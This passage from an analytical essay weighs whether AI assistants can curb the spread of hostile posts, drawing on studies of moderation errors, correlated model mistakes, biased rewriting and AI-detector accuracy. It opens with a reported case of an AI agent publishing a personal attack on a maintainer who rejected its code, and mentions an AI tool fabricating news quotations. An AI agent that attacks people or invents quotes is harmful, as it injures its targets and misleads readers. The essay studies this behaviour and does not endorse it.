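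Shambaugh also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a programming god and contained the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It had none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and even included the rule "Don't be an asshole".

The rejected code and the attack are public record, but it is unclear how independently the agent acted, because nobody can verify the operator's account or confirm that the file is genuine. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. He cites 59 hours of continuous activity and research too fast for a human as evidence for the first possibility. The case is good evidence that an agent can publish a personal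 attack, but weaker evidence that it will do so unprompted.

Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. This is an informal count by the target of the attack, but it suggests that an AI-written attack can persuade people. AI also added false material to the coverage of the attack. The news site Ars Technica published quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them.

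Agents that start attacks offset assistants that withhold them, because in a branching process one new attack adds as many shares on average as withholding one share prevents.

No one knows how often agents start attacks. In November 2026, nine months after the incident, Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment.

### What makes an assistant restrain or amplify

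A system's makers seem to have the most influence. With the same kinds of hateful user, Claude and ChatGPT gave no high-risk responses and Arya gave 162. That comparison can't separate the effects of training from those of the hidden instructions that companies add afterwards. Brach and colleagues tentatively suggest that anger is rare on Moltbook because developers usually train models to avoid hostile language.

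Training a model to refuse hostile requests doesn't guarantee that it will refuse in every setting. Shambaugh writes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked through their websites. He reports no test of this, and the operator did not name the agent's models, saying only that they came from several providers. A model that would refuse in a chat window could still have written the post while working as an agent with a combative personality file.

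Instructions from the operator can change an assistant's behaviour quickly, but the effect depends on their form. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the instruction files that Moltbook supplies to agents. The files changed six times in 40 days. Rate limits and content filters altered the agents' behaviour immediately. Gentler guidance, such as advice to stay on topic, had no visible effect until Moltbook added it to the checklist that agents regularly carry out.

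This is a before-and-after comparison on one site, but it fits the matplotlib case, where the agent had "Don't be an asshole" as a general principle and nothing made it apply that principle before publishing. A required step would probably restrain an agent more reliably than a general principle. For example, an operator could make the agent check every draft for an attack on a named person and hold back any draft that contains one.

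The evidence on rewards for engagement is thinner. Baumann and Starnini told all their agents to maximize engagement, so they had no comparison group without that goal. Feng and colleagues looked at 9,214 Moltbook agents before and after each one's most upvoted post. Afterwards, 71% of them wrote posts less related to their stated interests. But agents drifted from those interests during their first week anyway, so the upvotes may not have been the cause. The study also measured changes in subject, not hostility. An agent told to maximize engagement could plausibly favour hostile posts, since negative posts draw more comments even on Moltbook, but no experiment here has tested this.

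The user's request also matters, but Dukić and colleagues found that risk depended more on the system than on how extreme the prompts were. Users got riskier answers as conversations went on, so persistence may help someone who wants an attack written, though switching to a more permissive assistant would probably help much more.

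## Telling hostile content from legitimate anger

The firebreak idea depends on assistants leaving legitimate content alone. This is easy with recipes and bus timetables, but much harder when a legitimate post contains insults or threats and a hostile one doesn't.

### Six hard cases

Suppose the attack on the school nurse leads to six more posts, and people ask their assistants to help write or share them.

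| Post | If the assistant declines | If it softens the post | If it passes the post on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse quotes the abuse she received | The target loses her voice | Readers can't tell how bad the abuse was | More people see the insults, as evidence against the sender |
| A news report of a threat against her | Readers don't learn of a danger | The threat sounds milder than it was | Readers learn of the threat, and its wording spreads |
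| Satire written in the voice of a bigot | The bigot escapes ridicule | The joke fails, and the post may look sincere | Some readers may take it literally |
| A furious, accurate complaint that an official ignored the threats | The official escapes criticism | The facts survive, but seem less urgent | The official faces criticism, perhaps with insults added |
| A call to protest outside the council offices | Fewer people hear of a lawful protest | Fewer people may feel a need to attend | People attend, and a few may want a fight |
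| A polite post asking whether "people like her" share the town's values | A coded attack loses a share | The attack stays, since there is no rude wording to remove | The attack reaches people who would reject a cruder one |

An assistant should usually relay the first five posts. The sixth is the only hostile one but also the most polite, so an assistant that judged posts by their tone could get all six wrong.

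Small details can determine whether a post is hostile or legitimately angry. A call to protest outside an official's home, for example, may be an attempt to intimidate the official. Recognizing satire depends on knowing who is posting and what their followers know about them, and an assistant may see only the draft. It could ask the user for context, but a hostile user can lie.

### Rude complaints and polite attacks

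Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) give examples of this problem in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*. They scored five million US political tweets with Perspective, a Google tool whose scores roughly indicate what share of readers would find a message toxic. One tweet swore at the Mexican government and its president, called them pigs and accused them of ruining a beautiful country. It scored 0.99. A tweet that thanked the Auschwitz museum for its "hospitality" to Jews scored 0.89, and one that proposed putting gay, black and Mexican people on an island scored 0.57. Of these three tweets, a filter set at 0.9 would block only the one about the Mexican government.

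That tweet insults people, so it arguably meets the definition of hostile content. But it also criticises a government, and an assistant that declined to send it would suppress both the insult and the criticism.

Habibi and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite toxic tweets. It changed the complaint about the Mexican government to say that the government was "making poor choices". It removed the swearing from the Auschwitz tweet but kept the thanks and a hashtag praising Hitler. It kept the proposal in the island tweet but used politer names for the groups. In these three examples, the rewriting weakened the political complaint and made the attacks more presentable.

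Across the whole sample, rewriting toxic tweets still changed the range of content less than deleting them, and it reduced their average toxicity score from 0.71 to 0.26. Deleting every tweet that scored above 0.8 removed only 3% of tweets, but changed the range of content about as much as deleting four of the 67 topics at random, which would remove 6% of tweets. Deletion affected insults against politicians most, and it also heavily affected tweets about racism and the Black Lives Matter movement.

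Softening could also help an attack spread. Habibi and colleagues trained a model to predict likes and retweets, and it predicted slightly more of both for the rewritten tweets than the originals had received. If that held for real posts, a softened attack might have a higher R than the original.

### How often systems recognise hostility

A system that reacts to particular words can mistake a victim for an attacker. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) distinguishes using hostile words from mentioning them. It cites earlier research in which classifiers wrongly flagged comments such as one from a person who said they had deleted a message calling a group dumb. According to the paper's full title, teaching systems the distinction helps.

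Systems also treat the same sentence very differently. For *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes combined 125 target groups with set phrases to make more than 1.3 million sentences, then ran them through seven systems. The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 with Perspective to 0.94 with a moderation tool from Mistral. For attacks on "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.42 to 0.94.

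Some of this variation comes from systems using different scales, so different scores can lead to the same decision. Mistral's tool flagged sentences that scored above about 0.63, and OpenAI's flagged those above about 0.40. But scores also varied with the group being attacked. Averaged over all seven systems, attacks based on sexual orientation scored 0.82, attacks on occupations 0.70, and attacks based on social class 0.58. An assistant with the same tendencies would protect some targets better than others.

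Slurs divided the systems further. For sentences that said something positive about black people but used a slur for them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.86 to 1.00 and OpenAI's moderation tool gave 0.02 to 0.14. A high score is reasonable, since the slur is an insult whatever follows it. But a system that judges text by the slur alone may also refuse to help a victim quote it. The test used sentences with no surrounding conversation and models that are no longer the newest, so it can't establish error rates for current assistants.

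Errors also depend on who is writing. Fasching and Lelkes cite research suggesting that toxicity classifiers penalise African American English more than other English. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes language models as biased against marginalised communities and dialects. If assistants have this bias, they will refuse more of the legitimate complaints written in those dialects.

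Published results on coded or implied hostility mostly cover older models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 had an F1 score of about 0.70 on implicit hate speech in languages with little training data, such as Bangla. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the system flags. If those shares are equal, a score of 0.70 means the system misses 30% of hateful posts, and 30% of the posts it flags are not hateful. Sarcasm and irony made the task harder.

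*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4o often misread hate expressed through metaphor. In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), GPT-4 did best on English datasets of implicit hate and DeepSeek-V3 on Chinese ones, so a result in one language may not hold in another. Current models probably do better, but these results don't show by how much.

Even if an assistant is fairly accurate, many of its refusals can be mistakes when hostile requests are rare. Suppose it refuses 80% of hostile requests and 3% of legitimate ones. If 50 of every 1,000 requests are hostile, it refuses 40 hostile requests and about 29 legitimate ones. If only 10 are hostile, it refuses 8 of them and about 30 legitimate ones, so nearly four fifths of its refusals are mistakes.

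### When every assistant makes the same mistake

Suppose a hostile post has to get past five assistants in a row, each of which misses 20% of hostile posts. If their errors are independent, all five miss the post with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five run the same model and miss the same posts, 20% get through, the same as with one assistant.

Different models fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often pairs of models accepted the same false statement. If each model makes an error with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong with probability

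p² + ρp(1 − p).

The average correlation between the models' written answers was 0.25. The table applies that figure to hostile posts, although the study tested factual claims.

| Errors of the assistants | Posts that two in a row miss | Posts that five in a row miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 0.03% |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 8% | about 1.6% |
| Identical | 20% | 20% |

The 1.6% figure is also based on the assumption that posts range smoothly from easy to hard to recognise, following a beta distribution. That percentage is about 50 times what it would be if errors were independent.

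Few reposts travel through five people in a row, but shared errors also matter in shorter cascades. Suppose each hostile share leads to 0.9 more on average (R = 0.9), and assistants handle half of all hostile shares but miss 20% of those. If the assistants err independently, R falls to 0.54 for every post, and the average cascade shrinks from 10 shares to 2.2. If they all miss the same posts, R falls to 0.45 for four fifths of posts, but the remaining fifth spread as if nobody had an assistant, and the average cascade is 3.5 shares.

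The difference is greater when R is above the critical point. If R is 1.5, the same assistants with independent errors would reduce it to 0.9 and end large cascades. With identical errors, a fifth of posts would keep an R of 1.5, and wider adoption wouldn't change that. People could also learn which wording gets through and use it everywhere. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity* describes research that trained models to write harmful text that existing detectors would miss.

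Using assistants from several companies would help, but perhaps not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. As assistants improve, they will miss fewer hostile posts, but they may increasingly miss the same ones.

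Specialised subjects show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Gorbett and colleagues also compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. With one method of reading that activity, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time, down from 9.8%. With another method, that rate rose slightly.

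These results are compatible with the wide disagreement that Fasching and Lelkes found, because models can disagree often and still share errors. If a strict assistant misses 10% of hostile posts and a lenient one misses 40%, they disagree on at least 30% of hostile posts, but the lenient one may still miss every post that the strict one misses. Researchers need to test directly how often assistants miss the same hostile posts.

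Shared errors can also block legitimate posts. Suppose five people each want to publish the same complaint, and each person's assistant wrongly refuses 5% of such posts. If the errors are independent, all five assistants refuse about three times in ten million. If the assistants use the same model and make the same errors, all five refuse one time in 20.

If each assistant wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate posts, a chain of five people stops 23% of them when the assistants' errors are independent, and 5% when all the assistants use the same model. Independent errors stop different posts at different points, so most complaints still reach some people. With a shared model, every assistant refuses the same 5%. If that model's errors depend on dialect or subject, one kind of legitimate speech could disappear wherever people rely on assistants.

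### When tidying a post changes its argument

An assistant that softens posts can also push a debate in one direction. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each original and rewrite from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

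The rewrites still moved in consistent directions. Gemma 3, a Google model, shifted posts in favour of feminism, legal abortion and most of the other topics, and against atheism. Models from other families had largely similar biases, so using a variety of assistants might not cancel them out. The main analysis included only rewrites that stayed on the same side as the original, since users would probably notice a complete reversal.

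Small shifts can add up as people respond to one another's rewritten posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled people who give their own first opinion a weight of λ and their contacts' posts the rest. Suppose the tool edits everyone's posts, and each edit keeps a fraction m of the distance between a person's opinion and the tool's own neutral point. If people also influence one another equally, the average opinion eventually shifts by

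(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

times the shift from editing everyone's first opinion once. With m at 0.9, this is about 1.9 times when λ is 0.3 and 4.7 times when λ is 0.1. In simulations on real social networks, where 60% of users had the tool, the eventual shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. Nobody has measured this amplification among real users.

AI writing can also make moderate views sound stronger. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to argue for one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and then asked each model to identify the position from the text it had written. By default, none of the models identified the position correctly more than 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 recognized a plain "agree" or "disagree" only about 14% of the time, and moderate views were often identified as strong ones. The models may have made some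 of these errors when reading the text rather than when writing it.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with human readers. British writers produced political paragraphs with and without AI help, and readers rated them without knowing which had been written with AI. With AI, writers seemed 3.7 points less angry on a 100-point scale, but 4.5 points more extreme. An assistant could therefore make a conversation seem calmer but the people in it seem further apart in their views.

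Telling the models to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce this effect. Choosing the least distorted of several drafts cut it by more than half, but writers then preferred the AI version to their own in 49% of cases, down from 59%. A company that wanted to keep its users would have little reason to choose drafts this way.

### Whom the assistant serves

People who object to restraint on grounds of autonomy can argue that an assistant should serve its user faithfully. A translator who leaves out an insult misrepresents the speaker, and a secretary who quietly rewrites a letter makes a decision that belongs to the person signing it. On this view, Cleo is responsible for what she says about the nurse, and her assistant should help her say it.

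A second objection is that firebreaks give AI companies power over what people say. A company that changes its model can change what millions of people find easy to say, whereas a secretary who refuses a task affects one employer. Those millions did not vote for the change and may be unable to appeal it. The objection is stronger if firebreaks work, because when an assistant wrongly blocks a complaint, it also keeps the complaint from everyone who would have seen it shared.

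Existing law may do little to limit slanted rewriting, at least in Europe. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that such rewriting probably falls outside the main duties in the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act. Sandra Wachter, one of the researchers, says in the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) that the law has yet to catch up with this kind of influence.

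Defenders of restraint can reply that if an assistant declines to write Cleo's post, she can still write and publish it herself. A human ghostwriter may also refuse to write a threat, and Cleo's wishes don't cancel the nurse's interests. This is a good answer to the charge of censorship, but it is hard to reconcile with the firebreak idea, which works only if some people give up. Those people may include users who depend on an assistant because of a disability or because they are writing in a second language. The reply also doesn't justify secretly softening a post, because users can't undo a change they don't know about.

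Another reply is that users would still have a choice, because the assistant could mark what it changed, explain why, and let them send the original. But people don't always use such control. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and writers changed it only 23% of the time. In a follow-up experiment with 669 new writers, general warnings that AI might distort their opinions didn't reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it to their own. A notice that pointed to a specific deleted sentence might work better, but the experiment didn't test one.

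Letting users override refusals also weakens restraint. If half the users who meet a refusal override it, e falls by half. And the public can't learn from notices to individual users how often a company's assistants refuse, or whose posts they refuse most.

Defenders can also point out that a company still influences debate when it tells its assistant to help with everything, because the assistant then gives hostile people unlimited skilled help with their attacks. In one of Röttger and colleagues' experiments, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the same writers' unaided paragraphs did. But this argument doesn't settle where help should stop or who should decide. Critics can also answer that making a user's message more effective respects the user's choice in a way that replacing the message doesn't.

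It matters who decides because a single instruction can change a system's slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a feature on X that uses Grok, an AI model, to explain posts. For 78 posts about abortion, its statements supported anti-abortion posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers traced most of this gap to one line of X's instructions, which asked for "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives where necessary. When they removed that line, the remaining bias was not statistically significant. They could run this test because X had published the instructions. A bias from a model's training would be harder for outsiders to trace.

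## How much sharing passes through assistants, and how it can go round them

An assistant can hold back only the hostile posts that pass through it. Although AI now writes a large part of the text on some platforms, users can repost hostile content with one tap and no assistant, and a user whose assistant refuses to write a post can write it by hand or try another product.

### How much social media text AI writes

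The largest recent counts of AI-labelled posts come from Pangram and GPTZero, which sell AI detectors and offer browser extensions that label posts as users scroll. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, analysed about a million posts of more than 50 words that Pangram's users had scanned and agreed to share. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, used 43 million posts that GPTZero's users scanned between February and October 2026. The table shows the percentage of posts that each detector labelled as AI, with Pangram's figures split by post length, as The Decoder published them.

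| Platform | Pangram, 50–250 words (April–June) | Pangram, over 250 words (April–June) | GPTZero (July–October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Facebook | – | – | 25% |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |
| YouTube | – | – | about 5% |

LinkedIn supplied a third of the posts in Pangram's data but 62% of the AI text, so averages across platforms are a poor guide to the places where people attack one another. On Reddit, AI wrote 11.6% of the top-level posts, but people wrote 98.1% of the replies, where quarrels mostly take place.

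Political discussion may involve even less AI. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) searched 51 Reddit communities for AI-written comments from 2022 to 2024. Communities devoted to discussion had the lowest rates, and the politics forum did not exceed 1.28% in any month. The estimate is from an earlier period and is deliberately cautious. It includes only long comments, about a quarter of those collected, and counts a comment as AI-written only when the detector's confidence was at least 99%.

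AI use has grown since then, but we know less about the growth than one widely reported trend suggests. *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the AI share in GPTZero's data rose from 10% early in the year to 19% by July. The early figure covers three platforms and the later one five, including Facebook, so part of the rise could come from the change in platforms. Since July the share has stayed between 18% and 19%.

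### How far to trust the detectors

A detector scores a text on features such as how predictable its wording is, then labels it AI if the score passes a threshold. Some human texts pass too. If p is the true AI share, d is the fraction of AI texts that the detector catches and f is the fraction of human texts that it wrongly flags, then

flagged share = pd + (1 − p)f, so p = (flagged share − f)/(d − f).

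*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applies a more elaborate correction of this kind to web pages, with error rates that vary by language and page type.

Suppose GPTZero catches 90% of AI posts. It flagged 13% of posts on X. If it wrongly flags 0.03% of human posts, the true share of AI posts on X is about 14%, and if it wrongly flags 5%, the true share is about 9%. On Reddit, where it flagged about 5% of posts, a false-positive rate of 5% would mean there might be no AI posts at all. The false-positive rate matters little for LinkedIn, where the true share would be at least 44% in either case.

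GPTZero reports a false-positive rate below 0.03%, and Spero reports 0.01% for Pangram. Independent evidence partly supports these figures. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on 1,992 human texts and AI imitations of them. Pangram made almost no errors, while GPTZero did less well and was unsuitable for texts under 50 words. The test used news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, not arguments on social media.

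Other detectors have done badly on social media posts. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested one designed for such posts on messages about disasters, and it flagged 39.0% of the AI texts and 37.8% of the human ones as AI-written. In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) found many false positives across a range of detectors, which also flagged liberal political text more often than conservative text. An apparent difference in how much AI political groups use could therefore come from the detector's errors.

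Text that an assistant has only lightly edited is even harder to identify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) confirms that Pangram and GPTZero rarely label human essays as AI, but Pangram's false-positive rate is much higher when its "mixed" label counts as AI use. This matters for restraint because an assistant that only polished a draft could have declined to.

Both companies' samples may also be unrepresentative, because people who install an AI detector may follow different accounts from everyone else and so see more or less AI text than average.

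### Private messages and posts by agents

The evidence on private messages comes from surveys, because browser extensions don't scan them. In a poll of 2,312 British adults in March 2026, YouGov found that 11% had used AI to rewrite messages, 11% to draft them and 9% to generate replies. It is unclear from the wording whether these percentages are of all adults or only of AI users. Among people born since the late 1990s, 17% had used AI to rewrite messages.

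American surveys that asked broader questions found higher numbers. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) surveyed 647 people in November 2024. Just over 10% used AI for messages to others at least every other day, and close to half had done so at least once in two weeks. In Verasight's *At home, people mostly use AI for writing and recommendations*, 45% used AI for personal messages, emails or social media posts. Only 10% of those respondents did not use AI personally, so the sample probably consisted mainly of AI users. None of these surveys measures what fraction of a person's messages an assistant handles.

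Even less evidence exists about agents that post for their users on ordinary platforms. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents by late February 2026, according to *When Agents Talk*, but they post mainly to one another. On X or Facebook, a detector can't distinguish a post an agent published by itself from one a person copied from a chatbot.

### A repost takes one tap

Figures for AI-written posts measure drafting, but most sharing involves no writing. Cleo can see the attack on the nurse and repost it to all her followers in less time than it would take to open an assistant.

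An assistant has the best chance to intervene when people write something as they share, such as the comment in a quote tweet. Before Twitter's 2020 prompt, assistants that helped with every quote tweet and no plain retweets would have handled only about 6% of sharing. The real figure would be much lower, because many of these comments are a few words long and most people write them unaided.

So the 42% for LinkedIn means that assistants could decline to write some of the opening posts there, not that they could decline 42% of reposts. Declining to write posts is useful, but it affects cascades differently from declining to repost. An assistant could decline reposts only if they passed through it, as they would with an agent that runs the account, a check built into a phone or browser, or an assistant that forwards messages on request.

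### Ways round a refusal

Users may still share a hostile post after an assistant refuses to help. Suppose assistants receive 100 hostile requests and refuse 80. Ten of the refused users override the assistant, 15 write the post by hand and five get it from another product, so the refusals stop 50 posts instead of 80. These numbers are invented, because nobody has published a count of what users do after a refusal.

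People probably get round assistants most often by writing hostile messages themselves, since most can already write an insult. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 American citizens, only 14% of those who used AI to write had sent whole AI-written messages or documents without editing them. About half had used it for research or ideas, so they might still write a hostile message if an assistant refused to help.

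Switching products is also easy. eMarketer's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports that 44% of American adults have used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft Copilot and 14% Meta AI. These shares add up to about twice the 49% who use chatbots at all, so many people have evidently tried more than one. A hostile user who tries several will eventually find one like Gab's Arya, which encouraged hateful users in most of its responses.

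A more determined user can run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and retrain. Companies can't enforce a refusal policy on a copy they don't control. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) took the role of a reasonably capable propagandist and produced 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics, some of them with models they had retrained. The posts became much harder to detect when the retrained model stayed private, and a study with human readers confirmed the result. People who get round refusals this way would therefore also be missing from the estimates of how much AI text there is.

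An agent run at home may still depend on a model that refuses requests for hostile content. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) explains that OpenClaw, the software behind many Moltbook agents, typically runs on the user's own computer but can call on larger models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. If one of those models refuses, the agent doesn't get its text, but the owner can then connect the agent to a different model.

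Accounts built to spread content have no hesitant user whom an assistant could talk out of sharing. *When Agents Talk* describes two spam campaigns on Moltbook that together peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute, more than 500 times the site's average rate over the study's 17 days. Other people's assistants could decline to pass such posts on, but that wouldn't reduce the number of accounts posting them.

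### Whether restricted users go elsewhere

Platform bans give the best evidence on whether blocking hostile content moves it elsewhere, though banning a community differs from an assistant refusing a request. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) found that after Reddit closed two large hate communities in 2015, more of their members than expected left the site. Those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the communities they moved to didn't become noticeably more hateful.

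That study couldn't track people after they left Reddit. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two banned communities to websites of their own. Both had fewer active users and posts after the move, so only part of their activity was displaced. But members of one, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before.

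Refusals probably displace a larger fraction of hostile sharing than bans do, because a banned community has to rebuild its audience on a site that fewer people visit, while Cleo loses only her assistant's help and can post to the same followers a minute later. But a person who shares on impulse may not bother to post without the assistant. After Twitter's 2020 prompt, few of the lost retweets reappeared as quote tweets, although people who wanted to attack someone may have been more persistent than the average user.

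### Who avoids a restraining assistant

No study has compared the assistants that hostile and non-hostile people use, but several findings suggest that the people who share hostile content most often are among the hardest to reach.

Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored almost a million LinkedIn posts for AI writing and ranked users by their average score. Politics was the subject of 1.6% of posts by the fifth who used AI most, compared with 5.9% by the fifth who used it least. Political posts aren't necessarily hostile, and LinkedIn users write under their professional identities. But if people who post heavily about politics on other platforms also write without AI, many of the arguments in which hostility develops won't pass through assistants.

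In YouGov's April survey, 85% of Americans thought AI tools should not be allowed to generate hate speech against protected groups, and 5% thought they should. An assistant that restrains hostile content would therefore suit most people. But the 5% could still matter a great deal, because a small group of users produces much of the hostile content on some platforms and has the strongest reason to look for a permissive product.

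Some heavy sharers might use AI more than other people. Wu and colleagues found that an author's posts drew more reactions and comments when AI had a larger part in writing them, so anyone who wants attention has a reason to use it. Hostile sharers who want an audience may therefore use AI but find ways around its restraints.

Moltbook might help settle whether hostile people have hostile agents. Each agent there has a public link to its owner's X account. According to PPC Land, *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* uses these links to compare what agents and their owners post. The same method could test whether owners who share attacks on X choose agents that also share them.

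To illustrate the effect of selection, suppose that 5% of users make 80% of hostile shares. Suppose also that 40% of everyone else have restraining assistants, but only 5% of the heavy sharers do. About 38% of all users would then have restraining assistants, but those users would make only 12% of hostile shares (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%). Restraint would be weaker still if the sharers without such assistants mostly followed one another.

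### More posts, each travelling less far

Assistants can also increase the supply of hostile content. A permissive assistant can write 50 versions of the attack on the nurse as easily as a single version. Even a restraining assistant may miss coded attacks. Total hostile sharing is the number of opening posts multiplied by the average cascade size, so it can rise even if every cascade shrinks.

With the branching formula for average size, restraint e on reshares exactly balances an increase in opening posts of

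eR/(1 − R).

If each post or share leads directly to R more shares on average, an opening post is followed by an average of R/(1 − R) shares in total. At R = 0.9 that is nine shares, and if restraint cuts R by 5%, opening posts can increase by about 45% before the total exceeds its original level. At R = 0.5 it is one share, and an increase of about 5% in opening posts cancels the benefit of the same cut.

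| R | Break-even increase when e = 1% | When e = 5% | When e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 12% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 45% | 90% |

For ordinary posts, an even smaller increase in opening posts would offset the restraint. Goel and colleagues found roughly 30 reshares per 100 opening posts on Twitter. At that rate, just over 1% more opening posts would make up for a 5% restraint in resharing.

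AI use could plausibly increase the number of posts by a few per cent. Wu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the posting histories of 44,936 LinkedIn users. Those whose AI use rose posted 10.7% more often in the second half, those whose use barely changed posted 5.7% less often, and those whose use fell posted 4.5% more often. Posting in the first group therefore rose by 17% relative to the second group, but by only 6% relative to the third. AI may not explain the whole 17%, because people who change their writing habits may simply be becoming more active.

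If 40% of hostile authors used AI and it made each of them post 6% to 17% more, the number of opening posts would rise by about 2% to 7%. That could cancel a restraint of 5% when R is 0.5, but not when R is 0.9. These figures are for LinkedIn posts in general. An assistant that refuses hostile requests shouldn't raise the number of hostile posts as much, and one that readily fulfils them could raise it far more.

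AI might also make each post spread further. In Wu and colleagues' data, engagement rose by 1.5% for every tenth of the AI score's range, or about 16% across the whole range if the pattern is constant. If R rose by the same proportion, it would go from 0.5 to 0.58, or from 0.9 to 1.04, which is above the critical point. But the engagement consisted of reactions and comments, not reposts, and the posts' length and lack of links explained most of the difference.

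People use assistants most at the drafting stage, so suppose assistants stop 5% of opening posts but only 0.5% of reshares. By the same arithmetic, total hostile sharing falls by about 5% at R = 0.5 and 9% at R = 0.9. Stopping an opening post also prevents all the reshares that would have followed, but the total falls only roughly in proportion to the opening posts stopped. The much larger reductions near the critical point come from restraint on reshares.

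### Combining the factors

Effective restraint can be written as a product:

e = adoption × handling × stopping.

Adoption is the fraction of would-be hostile sharers who have a restraining assistant. Handling is the fraction of their hostile sharing that goes through it, and stopping is the chance that the assistant permanently prevents such a share. If these were 40%, 25% and 50%, for example, their product, e, would be 5%. That would reduce the average cascade by about 31% at R = 0.9, and by about 5% at R = 0.5 or in a pure star.

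Adoption of 40% is optimistic but possible. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily and 49% use them at all, so reaching 40% would require most chatbot users to have an assistant that restrains hostile content. Fewer people regularly use AI to write: in YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, 17% of Americans did so at least weekly, up from 12% a year earlier, and 51% never did.

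Adoption and handling together imply that 10% of hostile sharing passes through assistants. This is close to the AI share of posts on X, so it is a reasonable guess for drafting there, but it is almost certainly too high for reposts at present.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at their illustrative values.

| Changed input | e | Fall in average size at R = 0.9 | Fall at R = 0.5 |
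|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 31% | 5% |
| Adoption 17% | 2.1% | 16% | 2% |
| Adoption 80% | 10% | 47% | 9% |
| Handling 1% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Handling 6% | 1.2% | 10% | 1% |
| Handling 75% | 15% | 57% | 13% |
| Stopping 10% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Stopping 90% | 9% | 45% | 8% |

Multiplying three averages also leaves out any connection between them. If the people who share most are the least likely to have a restraining assistant, adoption has to be measured by shares rather than by users. Using the 12% from the example of heavy sharers lowers e from 5% to 1.5%, and the reduction at R = 0.9 from 31% to 12%. The same people may also be the most likely to go round a refusal, which would lower the stopping rate too.

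Handling is the least known of the three inputs. It could be close to zero for someone who reposts by hand and close to 100% for someone whose agent runs the account, and no published figure shows how many hostile sharers are in either group. Surveys measure whether people use AI to write, and detectors examine posted text, but neither records which reposts went through an assistant.

How often a refusal stops someone from posting is nearly as uncertain, because measuring it requires data from two companies. The assistant's provider can count refusals but usually can't see what the user posts afterwards, and the platform can't see whether a refusal came before a post.
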